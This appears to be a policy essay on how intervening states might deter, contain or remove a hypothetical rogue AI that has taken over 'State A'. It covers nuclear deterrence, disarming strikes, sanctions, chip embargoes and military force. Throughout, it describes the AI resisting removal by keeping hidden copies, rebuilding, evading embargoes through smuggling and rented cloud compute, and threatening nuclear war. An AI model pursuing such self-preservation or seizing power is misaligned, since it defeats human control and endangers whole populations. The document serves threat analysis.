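Deterring State A from attacking its neighbours may be harder than deterring a human dictator. Generous and colleagues doubt that threats would work on a rogue AI. They say that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. The AI in State A would probably weigh costs well, but it would be difficult to find something it minds losing.

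Threatening an AI ruler's cities might not deter it, and would mean threatening people who had no say in what the AI did. Threatening to destroy copies of the AI might not work either. Shulman argues that developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so any goals that survive training probably don't depend much on one particular copy surviving. Such an AI would care instead that some copies remained, along with the means to rebuild.

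Shulman's argument centers on the AI's means to rebuild. Suppose the AI had a few remote sites with enough equipment to make the tools that make other tools, and eventually to restore a whole industrial economy. Shulman compares this to dense digital storage, which can hold the contents of a huge library in a small space. If a site could produce more parts than it lost to wear, the AI could start a nuclear war, lose nearly everything and rebuild. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, argued that an AI might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if it destroyed all of the enemy, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition. The essay's author replied that such agents would attack with a much smaller military lead than a democracy would want.

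Shulman concedes that such a site would have to be very large with current technology, and State A is a long way from having one. It still depends on foreign chips, and on power stations, cooling plants and repair shops at fixed locations, so the AI could lose a great deal in a nuclear war. State A also fails to meet the comment's condition, because it has far too few warheads to destroy all its opponents. The survivors would know that the AI had attacked them and would look for whatever was left of it.

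Deterrence depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to survive a nuclear war, rebuild and prevail, and on how much it values that outcome compared with its present position. Suppose it values its present position at 100 units and a world without opponents at 1,000. If it puts its chance of prevailing at 5 percent, attacking is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, and it does better to stay at peace. At 20 percent, attacking is worth 200 units and deterrence fails. The threshold is 100 / 1,000, or 10 percent.

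The units are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that every step State A takes towards making its own chips and repairing its own machines weakens deterrence. It also suggests that the intervening states can strengthen deterrence by spreading out their own industry and forces, since that lowers the AI's chance of prevailing. But they could accidentally weaken deterrence by convincing the AI that they would soon remove it. The AI's present position might then be worth only 30 units, and a 3 percent chance of winning would be enough to make war attractive.

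Threats against the AI's server farms and power stations would therefore work best if the intervening states made clear that they would spare these sites as long as the AI stayed within its borders. They could carry out some of these threats with conventional missiles. This policy would be uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to free State A, because it requires promising to leave the AI in power.

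### The dispute over a disarming strike

The intervening states could avoid this bargain if they were able to destroy State A's weapons before it used them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They note that the weapons are old and fairly simple, and that attackers cannot hack them directly because the weapons are not connected to a network.

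Submarines are the hardest targets. According to Winter-Levy, an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for vessels that can stay submerged for months. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and shipping makes the ocean noisier every year. Submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI could help by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of submarines. An attacker that missed one submarine would have achieved very little, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

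Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks these obstacles are mainly financial. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine, and laser-equipped satellites can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. A dense network of both could search the oceans and pass detections to underwater drones, which would track the submarines. He expects AI to make such projects affordable in the mid-2030s by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive.

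The same satellites could look for missile launchers mounted on trucks. These are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are, and Winter-Levy agrees that AI is good at sorting through huge numbers of satellite images. But the defender has inexpensive countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, hiding launchers in tunnels or driving them faster. The Modern War Institute article also predicts that AI will help the side that is hiding, which could feed false images into satellite systems or surround a submarine with drones that imitate it.

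Missile defence would have to stop whatever missiles survived. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal to spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* calls present defences grossly inadequate, since the United States has 44 interceptors with an accuracy of 55 percent each. His argument rests on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the cost of an extra weapon compared with the cost of stopping it. Defence is hopeless if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, but if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender can afford to keep building interceptors.

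Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would circle the whole Earth, so only a few would be over any launch site at the right moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If the number needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, Pimpale's network could stop a salvo of about 62 Hwasong-18s (100,000 ÷ 1,600), or fewer if the missiles were faster. That would be of little use against Russia, but it might be enough against what remained of a small arsenal.

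Command networks are the most uncertain target. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some states' bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not reach. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most likely way for AI to make a difference, perhaps by delaying the order to retaliate while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons. But an attacker can't rehearse either the hack on the real network or the whole operation without seeming to start a war, and the operation would have to work the first time against every kind of weapon at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to have located all of China's warheads, let alone act on the claim.

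Pimpale is probably right that money has been a large part of the problem, but he estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would still need two to five years to build what it needed, and its rival would adapt in that time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument for now when the target is a large nuclear power, but the question is much more open for a country with a small arsenal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that the United States could disarm China but expects the smaller nuclear powers to be significantly more vulnerable, because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. State A is comparable to these smaller powers in its number of warheads.

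### Which side would have the lead

Pimpale describes an attacking superpower whose AI is far ahead of the defender's. In this scenario, the intervening states are the ones that might have the resources to build the satellites and interceptors he describes. But a capable AI runs State A, so it is nothing like his technologically backward defender. The intervening states might have more computing power without having better AI.

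State A would also lack some of the weaknesses that make a surprise attack conceivable. Pimpale thinks the best opportunity for such an attack comes in peacetime, when countries such as Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and only a few submarines at sea. An automated force wouldn't tire and could keep its launchers moving all year, as long as the vehicles kept working. He also notes that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. An AI might need only seconds, so it could launch before the first warhead landed if it trusted its sensors.

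The AI ruler would also adopt new weapons faster than the intervening states. Winter-Levy expects armies to absorb an advance much more slowly than laboratories produce it, because they have to test it, rewrite their doctrine and persuade cautious leaders. Those delays would fall mostly on the intervening states. Even if they had a large technical lead, State A might change its defences before they were ready to attack.

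A first strike by State A to disarm the intervening states looks far less promising than one against State A. With 100 warheads, the AI could not target even the roughly 400 land-based missiles of the United States, let alone the submarines of several countries. Its best chance would be to hack the intervening states' command systems, but it would have to succeed against all of them at about the same time.

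Preparing such a strike would itself be dangerous. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a state about to lose its second-strike force may decide to fight while it still has one, because it cannot trust a stronger rival to spare it later. The essay sets aside wars that a misaligned AI starts deliberately, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI that saw thousands of interceptors going into orbit. The AI might not notice every preparation, however. Winter-Levy observes that better analysis of existing satellite data, unlike a new missile shield, would be almost invisible to an opponent. The intervening states therefore have reason to begin with the analysis.

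### State A's hundred warheads

Suppose the intervening states can destroy each of State A's 100 warheads with a probability of 95 percent. On average, 100 × 0.05 = 5 warheads survive. If missile defences stop 80 percent of those, one gets through on average.

The outcome can vary a lot around the average. Each warhead has a chance of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 of surviving the attack and then getting past the defences. If the outcomes for each warhead are independent, the chance that none of the 100 gets through is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The attackers would therefore have a 63 percent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

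| Chance of destroying each warhead | Share of survivors that defences stop | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2 | 13% |
| 95% | none | 5 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 80% | 0.01 | 99% |

To be 99 percent sure of escaping retaliation, the attackers would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each warhead. It is hard to see how anyone could know before attacking that the chance was that high.

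In reality the warheads' fates would not be independent, because many would share a submarine, a tunnel or a communications link. Suppose State A keeps all 100 on five submarines, 20 on each, and the attackers have a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine. On average, five warheads still survive and one still gets through. But the chance of sinking all five submarines is 0.95^5, or 77 percent, so the attackers are now more likely than not to escape without being hit. If they miss one submarine, however, they face 20 warheads, and about four get through.

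A shared cause could affect the whole arsenal. If the AI detected the attack in time and launched everything, the attackers would face 100 warheads and 20 would get through. If that had a 5 percent chance of happening and the attack otherwise worked perfectly, the average number getting through would again be one. Defences can fail together too, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others. The 95 percent is also only an estimate, and an error in it, such as overlooking a hidden tunnel, would affect many warheads at once. Governments should therefore pay more attention to the worst plausible outcome than to the average.

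Winter-Levy outlines an old argument among nuclear strategists over whether such odds are acceptable. Most academics hold that a strike that destroys 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal is hardly better than none, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani are closer to the academics, because they think even a strike that was 95 percent effective would leave the stakes unchanged.

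The case for damage limitation is stronger against an AI ruler than against a human one if the intervening states believe it will attack them eventually. They would then be comparing one warhead hitting them now with 100 later. But if they think containment can hold, they would be risking a city to remove a threat that might never arrive. The strike would also kill people in State A, whom a reversal is supposed to free. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The strike would only disarm the AI, which would still be running the country.

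### Limited war against nuclear states

Nuclear weapons have not stopped every attack on the states that have them. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in October 1973, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them out in about two months of fighting but forbade its aircraft to cross the line.

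The fighting in each case stayed near a border or on disputed or occupied land, and the attackers did not try to overthrow the other government. Ukraine has gone further. Its troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. In June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, it used smuggled drones to hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear reply. Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

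Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the survival of the United States. They expect nuclear powers to keep fighting each other through proxies, with the advantage going to whichever has better conventional forces.

So the intervening states could probably drive State A's forces out of a neighbouring country, sink ships carrying weapons or destroy a drone base near the border without starting a nuclear war. These actions would help containment, but there is no such precedent for reversal, since no foreign army has ever captured the capital of a nuclear-armed state.

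Foreign governments might try to strip an AI ruler of its power gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy in which a much stronger state takes a long series of small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war, until its rival has lost its power. According to the essay, nobody can reliably predict which step will provoke a nuclear response, because that depends on a leader's fears, domestic politics and sense of honour. An AI might be more consistent than a human leader, but foreign governments would have much less experience of interpreting its behaviour. If it saw where the steps were leading, it would have strong reason to set its threshold for nuclear use at an early step.

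Data centres would be an especially risky target. An attack on commercial servers in a human-run country is serious but leaves the nuclear command intact, whereas in State A the same machines might run the economy, the police and the missiles. The AI could mistake a limited raid on one data centre for the start of a disarming strike, and it might have only minutes to decide how to respond. The intervening states could reduce the danger by saying in advance which targets they would spare, though the AI would have to believe them. Pressure that destroys nothing, such as sanctions, carries less of this risk. Russia and North Korea have been under heavy sanctions for years, and neither has used a nuclear weapon in response.

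## What sanctions and blockade could achieve

Sanctions are less likely than an attack to start a nuclear war, but against an AI ruler they would have to work differently from most past sanctions. Cutting off a country's trade can work by *coercion*, hurting the country until its rulers give in, or by *denial*, withholding things it needs to grow stronger. Coercion requires a ruler who cares about the harm or a population that can force the ruler to respond to it. Denial can work even if the ruler cares about nobody, provided the country can't make or smuggle what outsiders withhold. Nobody has studied the economic isolation of an AI-run state, so any conclusion about State A is an inference from countries with human rulers.

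### Coercion and denial

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, uses "economic sanctions" only for coercion. Such sanctions make a country poorer until its government decides that the dispute isn't worth the cost, or until its people force the government to concede or overthrow it. He calls it "economic warfare" when a state tries to shrink an opponent's economy to weaken its armed forces, and a "strategic embargo" when it withholds only specific goods of military importance. He would judge sanctions mainly by how much national income the target loses, and economic warfare by how much the target's military production changes.

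Most of the ways coercion works would fail in State A, because the AI does not need to be popular and a hungry population could not overthrow it. Pape observes that even unpopular human rulers can often protect themselves by shifting the burden onto opponents and groups without political power. An AI could shift it onto the whole population. For example, if outsiders cut off its fuel, it could black out the cities and keep the data centres running.

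An AI that was indifferent to people would still want resources for its own goals, so outsiders might be able to bargain with it over small matters. For example, they could offer to sell it spare parts if it stopped its cyberattacks. But *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) argues that sanctions succeed only if defying them would leave the target worse off than complying. It notes that autocrats such as Saddam Hussein had little reason to accept demands that would mean losing their power and personal safety. The AI would lose nearly everything it had by giving up State A, and it is hard to think of a sanction that would leave it worse off.

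Coercion might work better before automation was complete, when the AI still needed some technicians and officers who wanted salaries, foreign medical care or a way out. After that, economic isolation would have to work mostly by denying the AI resources.

### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions cases from 1914 to 2000, which they split into 204 observations because some had several targets or goals. By their measure, sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of these observations. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so sanctions could succeed by contributing substantially to a goal that was only partly achieved.

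Pape had already criticized an earlier edition of the study, accepting only five of the 40 successes it claimed in 115 cases. He judged that force had settled 18 of the other disputes, that eight showed no evidence of the demanded concession, that six did not involve economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, responded in the same journal, which also published *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The counts differ largely because Pape credits sanctions only with what they achieve by themselves, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues also credit them for helping a military campaign. Pape's test is the better guide to whether sanctions could let the intervening states avoid a war.

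Newer datasets are much larger. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) includes threats that governments never carried out, because a country may give in before the sanctions start. Nearly half of its cases are trade disputes, and a government can change a tariff far more easily than it can give up power. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The database takes its outcomes from public documents and official announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, and those governments have an interest in claiming success.

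| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Sanctions contributed substantially to a goal at least partly achieved | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target conceded to sanctions without the use of force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target gave in partly or completely | 27%, or 38% of cases with a known outcome |
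| Morgan and colleagues, loose definition | The same | The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 41%, or 56% of cases with a known outcome |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | 455 cases about human rights, 1950–2023 | Total or partial success, by official accounts | About 40%, with another 40% still in force |

These rates mostly measure coercion. Morgan and colleagues define sanctions as attempts to persuade a country to change its policies, which would exclude an embargo meant purely to weaken it. Hufbauer and colleagues come closest to measuring denial with their category for attempts to impair a country's military potential, such as the Western limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Attempts in this category succeeded in 9 of 29 cases, or 31 percent, the same rate as attempts to change a regime.

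The success rates for regime change and military impairment differ more when Hufbauer and colleagues break the cases down by target. Attempts at regime change worked 78 percent of the time against democracies but only 23 percent against autocracies, while attempts to impair military potential worked 37 percent of the time against autocracies. When the target was already hostile to the country imposing the sanctions, regime change succeeded 15 percent of the time and military impairment 40 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if denial depended less on the ruler's willingness to give in. But there are few cases, and the successes against hostile targets include the two world wars, in which armies contributed most to the outcome.

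The embargo on Iraq served as both coercion and denial. The UN cut off nearly all of the country's trade in 1990, and the economic damage was so extreme that Hufbauer and colleagues leave Iraq out when they calculate average costs. As coercion, the embargo failed to remove Saddam Hussein, who stayed in power until the invasion of 2003. It largely worked as denial. The searchers who looked for banned weapons found no stockpiles and concluded that he had not restarted his nuclear programme. This was partly due to inspections and air strikes, but the embargo also made it much harder for him to rebuild his forces.

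North Korea shows the limits of denial. Felbermayr and colleagues list it among the countries that essentially all others sanction, yet it built a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons, however, are 1940s technology, and a poor country can make them with far fewer foreign parts than a modern data centre needs.

Under the strict definition used by Morgan and colleagues, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time and sanctions by one country 31 percent. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing sanctions at full strength from the start. This makes even more sense for denial, because a gradual embargo gives the target time to stockpile. Recent experience with total embargoes is limited, however. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, total trade bans affected 3 percent of country pairs in the early 1990s but less than a tenth of a percent since 2003.

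Some trade also continues under most embargoes. Russia made up much of the trade it lost after invading Ukraine by selling oil to China and India, and *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025) finds that sanctions reduced even its trade with the sanctioning countries by a relatively small amount on average. Sabatini and Isard (2025) say that many overlapping sanctions from different jurisdictions are difficult to enforce. A ban on a short list of goods, agreed to by every intervening state, would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything. Yoto Yotov, one of the economists behind the database, told The New York Times (2022) that sanctions are "economically very, very painful" but do not necessarily achieve their goals.

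### The record of blockades

A blockade uses ships, aircraft or troops to stop goods that sanctions alone would let through. In the First World War, the Allied blockade of Germany contributed to severe hunger, and estimates of the civilian deaths it caused range from about 400,000 to more than 750,000. Germany still obtained supplies from neutral neighbours and Eastern Europe, and fought for more than four years.

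The blockade of Japan in the Second World War is probably the clearest success for denial. Japan imported nearly all of its oil. American submarines, aircraft and mines destroyed most of its merchant fleet, and by the spring of 1945 its oil imports had nearly stopped. For lack of fuel, warships stayed in port and new pilots got little training. Yet the government did not surrender until August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack. Germany coped much better with its own oil shortage by building plants that made fuel from coal. They supplied most of its aviation fuel until Allied bombers wrecked them in 1944.

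More recent blockades have also hurt civilians without quickly forcing those in charge to give in. Israel stopped all supplies from entering Gaza on 2 March 2025 and let small amounts in again from 19 May. In August, UN-backed food experts confirmed a famine in Gaza City and the surrounding area, a finding Israel rejected. Hamas, which Israel was also fighting on the ground, agreed to a ceasefire in October but did not surrender.

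In December 2025, President Trump ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers sailing to and from Venezuela. One tanker, the Bella 1, fled across the Atlantic and switched to Russian registration before American forces seized it in January. The blockade provides little evidence of how long a country could hold out, because American troops captured President Nicolás Maduro less than three weeks after it began.

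A food blockade of State A would be cruel and achieve almost nothing, because the AI doesn't need food and the people who starved would be the ones the intervening states hoped to free. Exempting food and medicine would help, but it would not fully protect the population while the AI decided who got electricity and transport. The intervening states should expect civilians to suffer from any shortage the AI can pass on to them.

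### What an automated state would have to import

The effect of sanctions depends heavily on which goods they cover. When Italy invaded Abyssinia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, the product Italy could least do without. According to Hufbauer and colleagues, Britain and France feared driving Italy into an alliance with Germany. The table lists the imports that an automated state would probably find hardest to replace and how it might cope without them.

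| Import | Why State A needs it | How it might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | To run the AI and replace worn-out processors | Stockpiling, smuggling, renting computers abroad |
| Chipmaking machines | To make its own chips | Buying them early, or building cruder ones |
| Spare parts | To repair power stations, cooling systems and robots | Taking parts from idle equipment, or making simple ones |
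| Specialised materials | To make chips, batteries and the magnets in robots' motors | Recycling, or using inferior substitutes |
| Energy | To power data centres and factories | Domestic coal, solar panels, stored reactor fuel |

Chipmaking machines are the easiest of these to withhold. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each is about the size of a bus and needs regular maintenance by specialists, so a smuggler would find it very hard to hide one and even harder to keep it working. Chips are much easier to smuggle, because a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a suitcase. Naval patrols would therefore do little to stop them, and the intervening states would have to rely on the companies that make and sell chips to check their customers.

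An embargo on chips would also be pointless if the AI could rent the same chips over the internet. Chinese companies have used data centres in Southeast Asia this way. The intervening states would have to require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, and perhaps cut State A's data cables.

The effect of an energy embargo would depend on where State A got its energy. If its data centres ran on imported gas, they might be short of power within months, but if it had coal mines and its own solar panels, they could run for decades. The AI could also shift a shortage of energy onto the public more easily than a shortage of any other import. Chips, chipmaking machines and specialised parts therefore look like better targets, even though cutting them off would take longer to have an effect.

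### What the controls on China suggest

The closest real example is the American attempt to limit China's access to AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and tightened the restrictions a year later. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. China has also found legal and semi-legal ways around the rules. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced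 chips, learned that processors it had made for another customer had ended up in products of Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions.

China has replaced some of what it lost. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips with older machines. But Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips.

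The countries imposing an embargo can also choose to loosen it. In the same month, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful processor, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The controls had already cost American companies a lot of business, and critics argued that they encouraged China to develop its own chips.

An embargo would be harder for State A to survive than it has been for China. China has about twice State A's share of world output, a large chip industry and many thousands of experienced engineers, while State A makes no advanced chips. The AI might be a better engineer than any of China's engineers, but it would still need time to build and test machines, and the factories would be easy to see from above. The controls on China suggest that an embargo can keep a country well behind for several years but can't stop every chip.

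### Whether State A could outgrow the embargo

Sanctions might stop mattering if the AI's economy grew fast enough. In a Forethought essay on economic dominance, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world without fighting anyone. It would need to account for more than half of world output, accept a short-term loss of income, coordinate its companies and government tightly, and stop other countries from copying its technology.

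Copying would be hard to stop because AI's cheap mental labor is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are outside any one country. If American AI systems taught German workers to build robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

An AI ruler could meet all of these conditions except the share of output, and State A needs foreign factories for the same reason that Davidson's American companies do. The intervening states have the output but would find it hard to coordinate. Davidson thinks the most likely route to outgrowing the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their current controls on AI chips. An embargo on State A would be much the same policy, so his argument favours the intervening states more than the AI.

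He also suggests that a leading country could gradually separate its economy from others to avoid the sudden loss of essential supplies. An AI ruling through a figurehead could do this for years before revealing itself.

Davidson sets aside the use of force between countries, but in discussing whether a single company could outgrow the world, he says its government would have very strong security reasons to intervene. Foreign governments would have the same reasons to intervene against State A. They could refuse to sell it machines, intercept ships carrying them, or bomb the factories that used them. These measures would be a strong response while State A still depended on imports, but a much weaker one if its factories and machines were doubling in number within weeks, which Davidson thinks is possible in the long run. A coalition that took six months to agree on an embargo would then be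 far too late.

### Isolation and State A's growth

A calculation shows how much isolation might matter. Suppose the output of the intervening states doubles every ten years, which is growth of about 7 percent a year. If State A's output doubles every *d* years, it draws level after *t* years, when

8 × 2^(t/d) = 70 × 2^(t/10)

so that

t = log₂(70/8) ÷ (1/d − 1/10)

The logarithm is about 3.13. All the growth rates in the table are assumptions. Doubling in one year does match Davidson's guess for how fast physical capital, such as factories and machines, would grow soon after AI could do all human work.

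| State A's doubling time | Growth per year | Years until it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 41% | 7.8 |
| 5 years | 15% | 31 |
| 10 years | 7% | Never |

Slowing State A's growth would delay it much longer than shrinking its economy once. If an embargo cut its output by two-thirds overnight but let that output go on doubling every year, State A would draw level after 5.2 years instead of 3.5, a delay of less than two years. An embargo that did no immediate damage but lengthened the doubling time to five years would delay State A by more than 27 years.

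Nobody knows whether isolation could slow an automated economy that much. Studies of sanctions offer little help because they measure lost income. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues counted as successes, excluding Iraq, the average loss was only 3.3 percent of national income. An economy that needed imported chips for every new robot might suffer far more, but one that could make adequate chips itself might hardly slow down. The intervening states should therefore watch State A's rate of construction more closely than its total output. They could also speed up their own growth. If they doubled their output every five years and State A doubled its own every two, State A would need 10.4 years to catch up.

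### How long the chips would last

An embargo would also gradually reduce State A's existing stock of chips. If 9 percent failed each year and it couldn't replace any of them, 62 percent (0.91^5) would still be running after five years.

The 9 percent is an assumption, but it agrees with one set of measurements. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to 1.3 percent of the processors, or about 9 percent a year. The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because some of those processors may have worked again after a reset or repair, and Meta was running them very hard. With a loss of 3 percent a year, 86 percent would remain after five years. The AI could also run its chips at lower power to make them last longer, though failures in cooling and power equipment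 might shut down chips that still worked.

Smuggling and stockpiling would both weaken the embargo's effect. If State A had a million chips, it would lose 90,000 in the first year, fewer than the 140,000 that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale could keep the AI running but wouldn't let it expand very far, because at the same failure rate State A would be losing chips as fast as it gained them once it had about 1.6 million. Stockpiling would help the AI more. If State A doubled its stock just before the embargo began, wear would take more than seven years to reduce it to its original size.

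Better software could also make up for lost hardware. If it doubled the useful work each chip did every year, the remaining 62 percent of chips would do about 20 times as much after five years as the full stock did at the start. An embargo on chips would therefore be very unlikely to disable the AI, but it could leave the AI much further behind. If the intervening states had the same software and also doubled their number of chips every year, their computing advantage would grow from 9:1 to about 460:1 over the same five years.

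An embargo that worked would give the AI a reason to act before it fell too far behind. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off most of its oil. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to last about two years, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia. An AI that expected to lose its position might attack too, possibly with nuclear weapons. To lower that risk, the intervening states could sell State A enough chips to replace those that failed but not enough to expand its computing capacity. The AI would then have something to lose by attacking, and the intervening states could cut off the supply if it misbehaved. However, this would keep the regime they wanted to end in power longer.

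## Whether force could defeat automated defenses and remove the AI

An embargo might hold the AI back for years, but it would probably leave the AI in charge of State A. To reverse the takeover, the intervening states would almost certainly have to attack and risk nuclear retaliation. No army has fought a fully automated opponent. The best evidence comes from wars between humans and from a RAND study about an AI that has spread around the world, so any conclusion about State A is an inference.

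### Four military aims

An attacker could pursue four aims, roughly in this order:

1. Disable the AI's computing and power supply.
2. Defeat its automated forces.
3. Hold the territory.
4. Eliminate the remaining copies of the AI.

In wars between humans, a losing government often surrenders, which saves the winner much of the work of defeating its remaining forces. When the Japanese emperor announced his country's surrender in August 1945, millions of soldiers stopped fighting because he told them to. A few never got the order or didn't believe it. Hiroo Onoda held out in the Philippines until 1974, when his old commander came to relieve him of duty. If bombing destroyed the AI's servers in State A, nobody could order its drones to stop, and all of them might keep following their last instructions until they ran out of power or ammunition.

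Disabling the AI's computing would also have to be very thorough. If State A had a million AI chips and air strikes destroyed 99 percent of them, the remaining 10,000 could still run 10 to 20 copies of the AI, assuming each copy needs 500 to 1,000 chips, as in Shulman's example. That would be too few to administer a country but enough to direct a war. Cutting the electricity would be even less reliable, because large data centres have backup generators and the AI would give them whatever power was left. Ukraine kept fighting after Russian strikes in spring 2024 knocked out, by Ukraine's account, about nine gigawatts of its generating capacity, equal to half its peak demand the previous winter.

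An invading army that defeated the automated forces could enter State A, but factories could keep replacing the lost machines until troops reached those factories. Even troops who held every city and guarded the factories and server halls could miss some copies of the AI. At 80 terabytes, the weights in Shulman's example would fit on three of the largest hard disks now on sale. If searchers did find every disk, removing the AI would leave State A with no administration.

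Containing the AI would take much less force than removing it. If the intervening states could destroy State A's data centres and drone factories faster than the AI rebuilt them, they might never have to send in troops.

### The strengths of an automated army

An automated force could react in a fraction of a second, and its factories could replace losses in days or weeks, whereas a soldier takes nearly two decades to raise and train. It also wouldn't surrender out of fear, as tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers did in the 1991 Gulf War. In State A, attackers would have to destroy the machines one at a time or find a flaw common to all the machines.

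The war in Ukraine shows how much cheap drones can do in large numbers. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, a rate no air force could sustain with piloted aircraft. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine. Ukraine reported stopping more than 90 percent of them, but dozens still got through.

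Defending against such weapons is expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs perhaps $40,000. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American allies in the Gulf warned that they were running low on interceptors, according to CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*. The Libertarian Institute's *The Pentagon Has An Air Power Addiction*, an opinion article, cites a CNN report in which an unnamed source said that Iran still had hundreds or thousands of small boats and unmanned vessels after heavy bombing. While attacking State A, the intervening states would also need to protect their own airfields, ships and supply convoys from the same kinds of weapons.

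A simple model shows why their greater resources might not decide the battle. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed during the First World War that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a side's fighting strength is

effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

Suppose State A has 20,000 combat drones and the intervening states send 30,000 equally good ones. If all 30,000 arrive together, they win with about 22,400 left, the square root of 30,000² − 20,000². If they arrive by sea in three waves of 10,000, State A defeats each wave in turn and has 10,000 drones left. Real battles often fit the model poorly, but it helps explain why an attacker with nine times the output could lose if it had to send its forces in gradually from far away.

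### How far present weapons are autonomous

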